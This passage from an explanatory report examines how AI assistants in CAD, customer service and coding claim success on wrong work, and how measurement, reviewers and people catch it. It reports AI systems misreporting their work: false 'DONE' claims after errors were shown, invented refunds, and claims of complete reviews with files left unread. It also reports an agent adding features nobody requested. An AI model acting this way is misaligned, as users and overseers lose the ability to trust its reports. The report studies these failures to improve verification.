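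In another condition, the same model filled the separate roles of planner, coder and checker. The checker received the description and the measurements and decided whether the part was finished.

| Outcome of 156 attempts | Single-shot | Measure, then claim | Separate checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed, correct | 98 | 121 | 85 |
| Claimed, silent failure | 22 | 5 | 4 |
| Claimed, visibly broken | 33 | 0 | 0 |
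| Not claimed, correct | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Not claimed, wrong | 1 | 30 | 56 |
| **Silent-failure rate** | 14.1% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| **Claim precision** | 64.1% | 96.0% | 95.5% |

With the rule, the models made more correct parts and stopped claiming success on most of the wrong ones, but they used about 4,400 tokens per attempt instead of 950. The gain matters most when a product has many parts. If an assembly needs ten parts and each is independently correct 96 per cent of the time, all ten are correct about 66 per cent of the time. At 82 per cent, the rate for single-shot parts that open, all ten are correct about 13 per cent of the time.

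A model may leave an error uncorrected even after receiving a measurement that reveals it. DeepSeek made a flanged bushing whose bore should have run through all 30 mm but stopped at 15 mm. The harness reported the 15 mm depth. In its final reply, DeepSeek noted that the bore was half the required length but still wrote "DONE" with a confidence of 0.60.

The separate checker was about as precise but delivered far fewer parts. In 53 of the 60 failed attempts with this checker, the coder never produced a valid solid. Rodrigues and colleagues suggest this happened because the coder received the checker's comments instead of the measurements. The checker also held back 11 correct parts.

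This condition also tested whether disagreement between the roles is a warning sign. Each role listed the dimensions it believed the part had, and the disagreement score was the share on which they differed, from 0 to 1. The score averaged 0.52 when the team never built a valid solid and 0.105 when the part was correct. But it averaged 0.107 for the seven wrong parts that looked usable, so the three roles agreed as closely on those as on correct parts. The number of rounds the roles needed predicted failure just as well as the score.

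### The effect of the rule itself

Models in the measured condition had both the measurements and the rule. To separate their effects, Rodrigues and colleagues repeated the condition without the rule. The harness returned the same measurements, but a model could now send a program together with "DONE" and stop there.

When the model was free to skip the check, silent failures rose from 5 to 14, and claim precision fell from 96 to 68 per cent. The share of correct parts fell from 78 to 64 per cent, the same as with no measurements.

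The evidence is stronger for claim precision than for silent failures. If the rule had no effect, a difference in silent failures at least as large as 14 against 5 would arise by chance in about one in 18 such experiments. Qwen had no silent failures without the rule and two with it, the opposite of the overall pattern. The Sonnet and Qwen runs without the rule also took place three months after the others, and those Sonnet runs used a different service, so something besides the rule may have changed.

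### Whether stated confidence helps

A model's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 80 per cent of the parts it rates at 0.8 are correct. A common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts the attempts into groups by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |c_b − a_b|

Here N is the number of attempts, n_b is the number in group b, c_b is the average confidence stated for the attempts in that group, and a_b is the share of them that were correct. A perfect score has an error of zero. The single-shot models stated an average confidence of 0.97 but were right 64 per cent of the time. The error would be 0.33 if all the attempts were in one group, and Rodrigues and colleagues measured 0.32 with five groups. With the measure-then-claim rule, the error was 0.09.

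Confidence can also be useful for ranking parts, even if the numbers are too high. AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen correct part has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (ties count half), so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Each cell below gives the single-shot result, then the result with the rule.

| Model | Average confidence | Parts correct | Silent failures (of 39) | AUROC |
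|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.93 → 0.93 | 46% → 62% | 8 → 1 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.95 → 0.98 | 90% → 100% | 4 → 0 | 0.93 → no failures to rank |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.99 → 0.98 | 36% → 54% | 7 → 2 | 0.65 → 0.83 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 1.00 → 1.00 | 85% → 95% | 3 → 2 | 0.65 → 0.50 |

The calibration error fell because the models were right more often when they stated a confidence figure. Their average confidence barely changed. The calibration error excludes attempts with no stated confidence, and with the rule these must include many of Haiku's failures, since its average confidence was still 31 points above its success rate. Qwen's confidence couldn't warn of errors, because it was 1.0 whether the part was right or wrong.

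Coding agents are overconfident too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of the same model then inspected each solution and estimated the probability that it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73 per cent, but only 35 per cent of its solutions were correct. The corresponding figures were 77 and 22 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61 and 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. The AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, so the estimates hardly distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones.

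These reviewers could read the code but not run it, so they were in a position closer to the single-shot models than to the models that saw measurements. Asking them to look for bugs instead of judging correctness helped somewhat. For one repair, the ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line addition and gave it an 85 per cent chance of being correct. The reviewer looking for bugs traced the new data to the program's output step, correctly found that the program would drop it there, and gave the repair 25 per cent. On average, asking for bugs lowered the estimates by 13 to 15 points, but GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates equally for good and bad solutions. The other two models lowered theirs more for bad solutions, though with only 22 to 27 successes each, this difference could be chance.

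Newer models may be better calibrated, but overconfidence remains a problem. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

### How far the results on parts carry over

Rodrigues and colleagues' percentages depend heavily on their choice of tasks. Two of the 13, the L-bracket and a plate with counterbored holes, account for 19 of the 31 silent failures across the three conditions. Given how much the tasks differ, the single-shot rate of silent failure could plausibly be anywhere from 5.8 to 24.4 per cent. The difference between the conditions is more certain, because it remains when the ambiguous L-bracket is left out. Each condition then has 144 attempts, with 16 silent failures in the single-shot condition, 2 with the rule and none with the checker.

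The grader was too lenient at first and overlooked faults such as holes that stopped partway. When Rodrigues and colleagues tightened its checks and regraded 519 stored attempts, 18 passes became failures and no failure became a pass. Seventeen of the 18 were silent failures, more than a third of all the silent failures in that collection. There could be more in properties that the grader still doesn't measure. However, the engineer who scored a sample of the parts passed 3 of the 18 silent failures from tasks other than the L-bracket. Accepting that engineer's judgement would lower the single-shot rate to 12.8 per cent and the rate with the rule to 2.6 per cent.

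All four models are below the current frontier, and the parts are small and of kinds common in training material. Stronger models failed silently less often. Among single-shot parts that the engineer could open, 37 per cent of DeepSeek's and 31 per cent of Haiku's were wrong, compared with 10 per cent of Sonnet's and 8 per cent of Qwen's. The data did not support Rodrigues and colleagues' prediction that better models would improve mainly at producing valid solids and much less at getting them right. With the rule, Sonnet made no errors, so finding out where it or a newer model starts to fail would require harder parts.

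### False claims by software agents

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by eight models. It found 616 false successes, in which an agent might say, for example, that it had refunded $686 when the company's database had no record of a refund. These made up 36 per cent of the 1,730 failures but 6.2 per cent of all conversations. Reports often give false claims as a share of failures, which makes them look far more common than a silent-failure rate, which is a share of all attempts. The single-shot CAD models' silent failures were 39 per cent of their failures and 14.1 per cent of all their attempts.

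False successes made up 13 per cent of GPT-5.2's failures but 79 per cent of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to argue that an action must have worked instead of checking. False successes also accounted for 45 per cent of failures in airline tasks but only 3 per cent in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result on its own device. That fits the CAD experiment, where seeing the result also reduced false claims, but telecom is a single domain and may differ in other ways.

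In a second benchmark, where agents handle email, shopping and payments through code, agents reported success in 1,425 of the 1,879 failures that Advani counted, or 75.8 per cent. The models there were older, GPT-4o among them, and the count leaves out 3,120 runs that ended with no report.

The best current agents can do better. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents write code to make a robot handle objects, then judge whether they have succeeded. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 55 of 75 attempts. It claimed success in 54 of those and in 3 of its 20 failures, so 95 per cent of its claims were correct. For the two other agents, the figure works out at about 73 per cent.

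An agent can also misreport how it did the work. If an engineer asks for a bracket that complies with 20 documents and the agent says it checked the design against all 20, she can hardly verify that by looking at the bracket. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested such claims by asking 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review collections of files. The files fitted within each model's context, and a file counted as read if the model opened even one distinctive line of it.

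Smyth and colleagues planted defects in files and had AI agents review them. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 52.8 per cent of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5 per cent it did not disclose the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of the defects, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had opened every file. The researchers made the five review tasks demanding, partly because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce this behaviour, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work.

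*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled 435 reports that agents had written for real developers in the *SWE-chat* sessions, and found that 37 per cent contained at least one false or unsupported claim. One miscounted item in a long report was enough, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the work was wrong. Among claims that users had challenged and agents then admitted were wrong, 69 per cent overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". Sorting out a challenged claim took the user another 4.3 messages on average.

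### Asking another model to check

An engineer with no time to check each design might ask another model to read the record of the work. Advani tried this with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using several prompts. None distinguished false successes from real ones with an AUROC above 0.65, even when given the full task requirements. The models tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence that the job was done.

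A simple program that looks for word patterns typical of false successes scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If someone had time to review 10 per cent of the conversations, using the program to choose them would catch 72 per cent of the false successes, compared with 13 per cent using the best model. But half of the program's warnings would be false alarms, and it did much worse when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

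Newer models are more capable reviewers if they compare each claim with the evidence. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the records of the work. It found 60 per cent of the unfaithful claims when simply asked if it could find any, and 87 per cent when told to extract each claim, compare it with the record and look for known kinds of misstatement. With the second method, 91 per cent of its warnings were justified. The same team defined the kinds of misstatement and labelled the reports, so the method may work less well elsewhere.

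A record can only support claims about what the agent did and measured. If nobody calculated the deflection of the 29 mm bar, a reviewer can see that the claim is unsupported, but someone still has to do the calculation to learn that the bar fails. It is quicker to have the harness calculate the deflection before it accepts the claim, and attach the result to the closing message along with the file it measured and the load it applied. The engineer can then compare the 0.62 mm deflection with her limit instead of relying on the assistant's statement that the design is finished.

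## Why a design can pass its checks and still solve the wrong problem

Suppose the harness calculates the deflection of the 20 by 32 mm bar before it accepts the assistant's claim. The result, 0.47 mm, is within the limit, and the claim satisfies the measure-then-claim rule. But the assistant wrote the calculation script, and it assumed a downward load in both the design and the script. If the pipe pushes along the wall, the bar still bends too far and the pump moves out of line.

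An engineer who receives a calculated design needs to know three things about it:

- Does the specification match the brief? It doesn't if she meant a sideways load and the assistant specified a downward one.
- Is the specification a well-posed problem, one that has a meaningful solution? It isn't if the supports leave the bracket free to slide along the wall.
- Did the solver solve that problem accurately? It may not have if it stopped too early.

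A specification with the wrong load direction can be perfectly well posed, and a solver can solve it to many decimal places.

### Three records for three questions

AgenticTO, the topology-optimization agent that Yang and Wang built, keeps a separate record for each question.

The agent writes its interpretation of the brief as a typed specification, where every entry has a fixed form. A load, for example, consists of a region and a force in each direction, with no record of why the load acts there. Other entries give the size of the block the part may occupy, the units, the stiffness of the material, the supports, and any regions that must stay solid or empty. The volume fraction is the share of the rest of the block that material may fill, so an extra solid pad adds material to the part even if the volume fraction stays the same.

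Thirteen fixed rules then check whether the problem is well posed and whether the computer can handle it. Four of them only advise, for instance that the grid is too coarse for the smallest feature. The other nine can block the solver:

| What the rules check | A fault that blocks the solver |
|---|---|
| Supports (2 rules) | The part can still slide or turn |
| Loads (2 rules) | More than half of the force acts where the part cannot move |
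| Solid and empty regions (2 rules) | The same spot must be both solid and empty |
| Supports and loads in empty regions (1 rule) | A load acts entirely inside a region that must stay empty |
| Grid and memory (2 rules) | The problem does not fit in the graphics processor's memory |

After the computation, the solver issues a certificate if the result meets six conditions. The most important concerns the accuracy of the computed displacements:

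r = ‖f − Ku‖ / ‖f‖ ≤ 10⁻⁵

Here f is the specified load, u the computed displacements and K the structure's stiffness. Ku is the load that would produce those displacements, so r is the relative mismatch between Ku and f. The design must also have stopped changing, use the specified amount of material, and keep the solid and empty regions exactly as specified. The last two conditions concern the processor's memory. The certificate does not cover stress, buckling or manufacture.

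### More correct specifications, and more wrong ones

Yang and Wang tested the agent on 50 written briefs. Forty were complete, seven left out a fact that changes the design, and three were impossible as stated. One of the seven describes a bracket that bolts to a wall and gives the footprint of the pump on top of it. It then says "Design it for the pump", without giving a load. (The stored answer is 250 N downward.)

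Each brief had a reference reading. A program converted the units and compared the agent's specification with that reading, counting different descriptions of the same geometry as equal. The right response to the three impossible briefs was to refuse.

The main model was OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol. In the simplest condition, it wrote the specification as text. In another, it used tools that showed which surfaces it had selected, checked the rules, and drew the supports and loads. In that condition, it could not ask questions and was told to choose a reasonable value for anything the brief did not specify.

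| How the model worked | Right (of 50) | Wrong, delivered as finished | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 37 | 1 | – |
| Text, with format errors reported back | 42 | 4 | – |
| Tools, no questions | 44 | 6 | – |
| Tools and questions | 50 | 0 | 59 |
| Tools, questions only about its own stated assumptions | 47 | 3 | 6 |

The tools raised the number of correct outcomes from 37 to 44, but they also raised the number of wrong specifications delivered as finished from 1 to 6. With text only, the model returned no valid specification for 12 of the solvable briefs, because it either made a format error, such as describing a washer as a cylinder of zero length, or refused. With the tools, it delivered a specification for all 12, but four were wrong, which an engineer would not notice as quickly as a missing specification.

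Part of the change comes from the instructions, which let the text-only model refuse an incomplete brief but required the model with tools to guess. The geometric tools may also have contributed less than the totals suggest, because reporting only format errors back to the model gave 42 correct outcomes.

All six wrong specifications passed every rule. Five contained a guess about a missing fact, and one added solid bosses to a television bracket, although the brief was complete and had not requested them. The consequences varied widely. The brief for a sensor arm omitted the direction of gravity, and the agent chose the wrong one. The resulting design flexed 164 per cent more under the intended load than the reference design. A gearbox bracket had effectively no material to carry the intended load. Three other designs were 0.7 to 2.5 per cent stiffer than the reference, but only because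 they used 3 to 10 per cent more material than the engineer had allowed.

Disclosure did little to single out these six, because the agent's closing messages mentioned an assumption for all 47 specifications it delivered. Yang and Wang then had the agent label every entry as stated in the brief, derived from it or assumed. In that run it delivered eight wrong specifications, and each had a wrong entry labelled as assumed. But 25 of the 39 right specifications also had design-changing entries labelled as assumed. An engineer who reviewed every specification with such a label would have caught all eight errors, but would have had to check 33 of the 47 specifications.

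A program that looked for numbers with no source in the brief did no better. It flagged three of the six wrong specifications from the original run. It missed the sensor arm because the 20 N figure had a source in the brief, even though the specification had the force pointing the wrong way.

### What the rules and the certificate let through

To test the rules directly, Yang and Wang took the 47 reference specifications that pass them all and introduced one fault at a time.

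| Fault | Caught |
|---|---|
| Every force set to zero | 47 of 47 |
| Supports reduced to one that holds in one direction | 47 of 47 |
| A load moved onto a fixed support | 43 of 46 |
| A load moved into an empty region | 8 of 8 |
| **All faults of the kinds the rules target** | **145 of 148** |
| Forces reversed | 0 of 47 |
| Forces multiplied by 1,000 | 0 of 47 |
| Amount of material changed | 0 of 47 |
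| An unrequested solid pad added | 6 of 47 |
| A support moved to the opposite face | 15 of 38 |
| **All faults that change the intended problem** | **21 of 226** |

The rules caught those 21 only because the change happened to break something else, as when the new pad overlapped a region that had to stay empty. Yang and Wang chose the faults themselves, so the percentages don't predict how many of an agent's errors the rules would catch. The zeros are more informative, because a bracket that a pump pushes upward is as well posed as one that it pulls downward, and a rule can't detect the wrong direction without using the brief.

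The certificate can also pass a design for an impossible brief. In one such brief, the load on a valve bracket enters through a pad on its top face, but the pad lies inside a region that must stay empty so that the valve handle can move. Yang and Wang switched the rules off and gave this problem to the solver. The solver converged in 76 steps, and the design passed all six conditions, with r at 8.8 × 10⁻⁶. Under its load, the certified design deformed about 380 million times as much as a corrected version with the pad moved out of that region.

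This happens because the solver represents empty space as an extremely soft material. The equations therefore still have a solution when a load is applied in empty space, and the solver found it accurately. The rule against loads in empty regions normally blocks the problem before it reaches the solver. Yang and Wang constructed the case to show the mechanism, so it can't be used to estimate how often such failures would occur. The agent also refused all three impossible briefs when it received no feedback from the rules.

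Of 486 recorded computations, 11 finished without converging on a design, and the certificate blocked their release as intended. The other two impossible briefs, for parts that were not held in place, failed in the solver when the rules were off.

Even a correct specification can change before it reaches the solver. In 14 complete sessions that ended in a certified part, AgenticTO chose a final grid two to eight times finer than specified. Its smoothing filter spans a fixed number of grid cells, so a finer grid allows finer detail, and the released part solves a slightly different problem from the one specified. The certificate records the change, but AgenticTO never asks the engineer to accept it.

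### Fifty out of fifty, with 59 questions

When the agent could ask questions, all 50 outcomes were right. The simulated user was a program with access to the reference reading. The agent offered it two to four possible answers, and if none matched, the program supplied the correct fact. An engineer who hasn't thought about the pipe could not supply that fact, so Yang and Wang treat the result as an upper limit.

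Five of the six errors that disappeared were on incomplete briefs, where the agent had previously had to guess. Only 14 of the 59 questions concerned incomplete briefs, and the other 45 were spread over 26 of the 40 complete ones. AgenticTO lets the agent choose its questions, whereas consequence-guided clarification calculates whether an answer would change the design.

When the agent was allowed to ask only about entries it had labelled as assumed, it stopped asking questions on complete briefs, but three errors came back. In each case, the agent had labelled the wrong entry as assumed and then not asked about it.

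The second provider's model, Claude Opus 5.5, had the same tools and asked only seven questions, none of them on complete briefs. It got 46 briefs right and delivered four wrong specifications. The four-brief gap between the models could be chance. In two of the wrong specifications, the model guessed loads it could have asked about. In the other two, it worked in kilonewtons and millimetres but left the material's stiffness in megapascals, which made the metal 1,000 times too stiff. It had no reason to ask about that, and none of the 13 rules checks for it. A rule that rejects implausible stiffnesses would have caught both errors, but only 14 of 47 similar slips that Yang and Wang introduced, because steel that is 1,000 times too soft still falls within the range of real materials.

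### How firm these numbers are

Yang and Wang wrote the briefs themselves, using Claude Opus 5.5 to draft both the briefs and their reference readings. This may have favoured the second provider. The briefs give coordinates and volume fractions rather than performance targets, such as 0.5 mm of deflection, which would leave more to interpret.

The two researchers also decided which departures from the reference were acceptable. They judged 41 contested outputs separately and agreed on 33. Five of the eight disagreements were over square support patches that represented round washers. One researcher accepted them, and the other objected that a square as wide as the washer covers 27 per cent more area. Using the second researcher's verdicts would raise the result with tools from 44 to 45. Before either researcher reviewed the contested outputs, that result was 42, with eight wrong specifications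 delivered.

The increase in wrong designs is more reliable than any single count. When Yang and Wang repeated both conditions on all 50 briefs, the text-only model delivered three wrong designs and the model with tools delivered eight.

### Tests and proofs that share the misreading

Software tests can have the same flaw as the bracket's checking script. Suppose a requirement says that a controller must stop a pump at 80 °C. This refers to the motor's temperature, but a model takes it to mean the water's. If the model writes both the program and the tests, the tests will supply water temperatures and the program will pass them all.

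*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), a study of automated program repair, ran each test that a model had written on the faulty program, the model's repair and the developer's repair. A few tests passed on the model's repair but failed on the developer's, because they were based on the model's idea of the correct behaviour.

An AI assistant can also misread a requirement because of the existing code. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models wrote tests for programs with known bugs. A useful test fails on the faulty program and passes on the corrected one. Only 2.98 per cent of the tests did so, about 104 per model. Substantially more of them passed on the faulty program and failed on the corrected one than when the tests were written from the corrected code. An engineer who asks for tests after the program exists may therefore get tests that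 check what the program already does instead of what she wanted it to do.

Coverage, the usual measure of a test suite, is the share of the program's lines that the tests run. It doesn't show whether the tests check for the right results, because a test runs the same lines either way. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) found that 623 of 14,320 generated tests, or about 4 per cent, failed because the expected result was wrong. These errors showed up because the expected results differed from the program's. If the same model had written the program from the same misreading, the results would have matched and the tests would have passed.

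Tests written from an incomplete requirement can have the same gaps. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) planted faults in programs and counted how many passing tests caught all of them. In 25 scenarios from one project, the requirement named only a few fields of a response, but the developers' test compared the whole response. Only 9 of the agents' 320 passing tests in these scenarios caught every fault. In another project, the developers' tests opened a sample document. Agents' tests that also opened one caught every fault 81.8 per cent of the time, compared with 24.6 per cent for tests that built their own starting data.

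A mathematical proof is much stronger than a set of tests because it covers every possible input. The verifier for the programming language Dafny proves that a program satisfies formal conditions, which someone has to write alongside the program. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) warn in *claimcheck* that a proof of a narrower property than the one requested is worthless and still passes every check. For example, a sorting program could have a valid proof that its output is as long as its input, but that wouldn't show that the output is sorted.

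*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) suggests how large the gap between passing a check and meeting a requirement can be. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote code for a set of standard programming puzzles, the Dafny verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but only 1.9 per cent had a proof that depended on a property or function defined in the specification. The second figure describes the form of the proofs, and a condition written out in full might capture the requirement without using any such definition, so the other proofs were not necessarily empty.

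Amster and colleagues' remedy includes translating the formal statement back into plain language so that the author can compare it with her original requirement. Testing concrete examples may work better than asking for another opinion. *AfterVibe* (2026) summarises earlier work in which researchers ran formal specifications on actual cases and caught errors that a language model acting as judge had missed. For the pump controller, a single example with cool water and a motor at 85 °C would expose the misreading if someone who knows what the requirement means supplies the expected result.

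### Reviewer models and missing information

A reviewer model that sees the original brief is more independent than a test written by the designer. AgenticTO included a reviewer that compared the brief with pictures of the supports and loads from three sides. It corrected one of Claude's four errors, the one in the gearbox bracket. Pictures could not have shown the two unit errors, because a metal 1,000 times too stiff looks the same as one with the correct stiffness. The main model had got everything right before the review, so the reviewer had nothing to correct.

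Omissions may be especially hard for reviewers to notice. The clearest numbers come from psychology, where Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. In all seven cases they missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The experiment did not count false alarms, so together the reviewers might also have raised many baseless objections.

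The result fits the studies of missing requirements, in which agents rarely asked about a constraint they had never seen. It also suggests using several different reviewers, although a gap in the brief would affect them all. For example, if the brief never mentions the pipe, no reviewer can find a mismatch between the brief and a bracket designed for a downward load.

### What people catch

An engineer knows things that the brief leaves out, so she might catch errors that the programs can't. Few studies have measured this directly, and the best-controlled one tested students. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four GPT-5.1 solutions to introductory physics problems. Two of the solutions were wrong, and both contained errors that the model had made in most of 100 attempts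 at the problem.

The students accepted a wrong solution in 6 of 76 judgements (7.9 per cent) and rejected a correct one in 16 of 76 (21.1 per cent). If 20 of 100 solutions were wrong, students judging at these rates would accept one or two of the wrong ones and reject about 35 solutions, nearly half of them correct.

Students who used AI more often judged less accurately (a correlation of −0.36), though with 38 people and four problems this is weak evidence. The survey task was also easier than real work because students were told to look for errors, and the problems were short and complete, each with one correct answer. The survey tested whether students could spot bad physics, which is a different skill from noticing that a sound calculation answers the wrong question.

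People may not check an AI's output at all, even when told to. In *Use of AI as a Design Aid*, Hekman (2026) let 52 students in 15 groups use AI to design a 15-to-1 gear train and told them to verify its answers. Seven groups documented some use of AI. Two groups relied on it for most of their calculations, and one of the two trusted the output without question. Grades showed no clear relation to how much a group had used AI, but Hekman had given everyone a worked solution to the first half of the project, which would have limited the effect of any AI errors.

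Hekman then tried the task with Microsoft Copilot, running GPT-5.1. It chose the right numbers of teeth but sized the second pair of gears for the wrong speed. When it calculated the diameter of a shaft, it treated the steady torque as if it alternated like the bending load. It corrected both errors when told about them, but the user had to know enough to point them out. Its choice of bearing was correct, but Hekman suspects that students took it for a mistake because it differed from the textbook's.

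Apart from the engineer who scored parts for Rodrigues and colleagues, the evidence from professionals consists mostly of single cases. In *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (2026), a practising physicist questioned an AI about the design of a detector for a proposed particle collider and caught a factor-of-two error, a circular argument and several unsuitable choices of technology. Later editing, also done with AI, revealed inconsistent numbers and unsupported claims that the physicist had missed despite careful questioning.

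*Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (2026), a case study of GPT-6 Astra, likewise concludes that professionals still need to verify the model's output. Estimates of an assistant's benefit can easily omit the time this takes. Yang and Wang calculated that an expert would need about 104 seconds of typing and clicking to set up and release a part by hand in AgenticTO, and 25 seconds if she pasted an existing brief into the assistant. The 25 seconds exclude checking the specification against the brief, the only step that could have caught the six wrong specifications.

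What the engineer checks the design against also matters. Gass's *Prudent AI Integration in Technical Decision-Making* describes wiring a heat pump in a house. The data plate on one unit required wiring for at least 22 A and a breaker of no more than 30 A. The AI recommended a common size of copper wire that Gass says is generally limited to 20 A in this application. It sometimes proposed a single-pole breaker where the 240 V supply needed a two-pole one, and it didn't mention that outdoor wiring has to withstand water. Its arithmetic was correct, but it had assumed a typical installation instead of this one.

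This is the designers' own account of one job, and its dialogue is partly reconstructed, so it can't show how often such advice is wrong or how often people notice. But the designer found the faults by comparing the advice with the data plate and the electrical code, neither of which came from the AI. For the bracket, the comparable check is against the pipe drawing, which shows that the pipe pushes along the wall, whereas rerunning the assistant's script would only return the same 0.47 mm.
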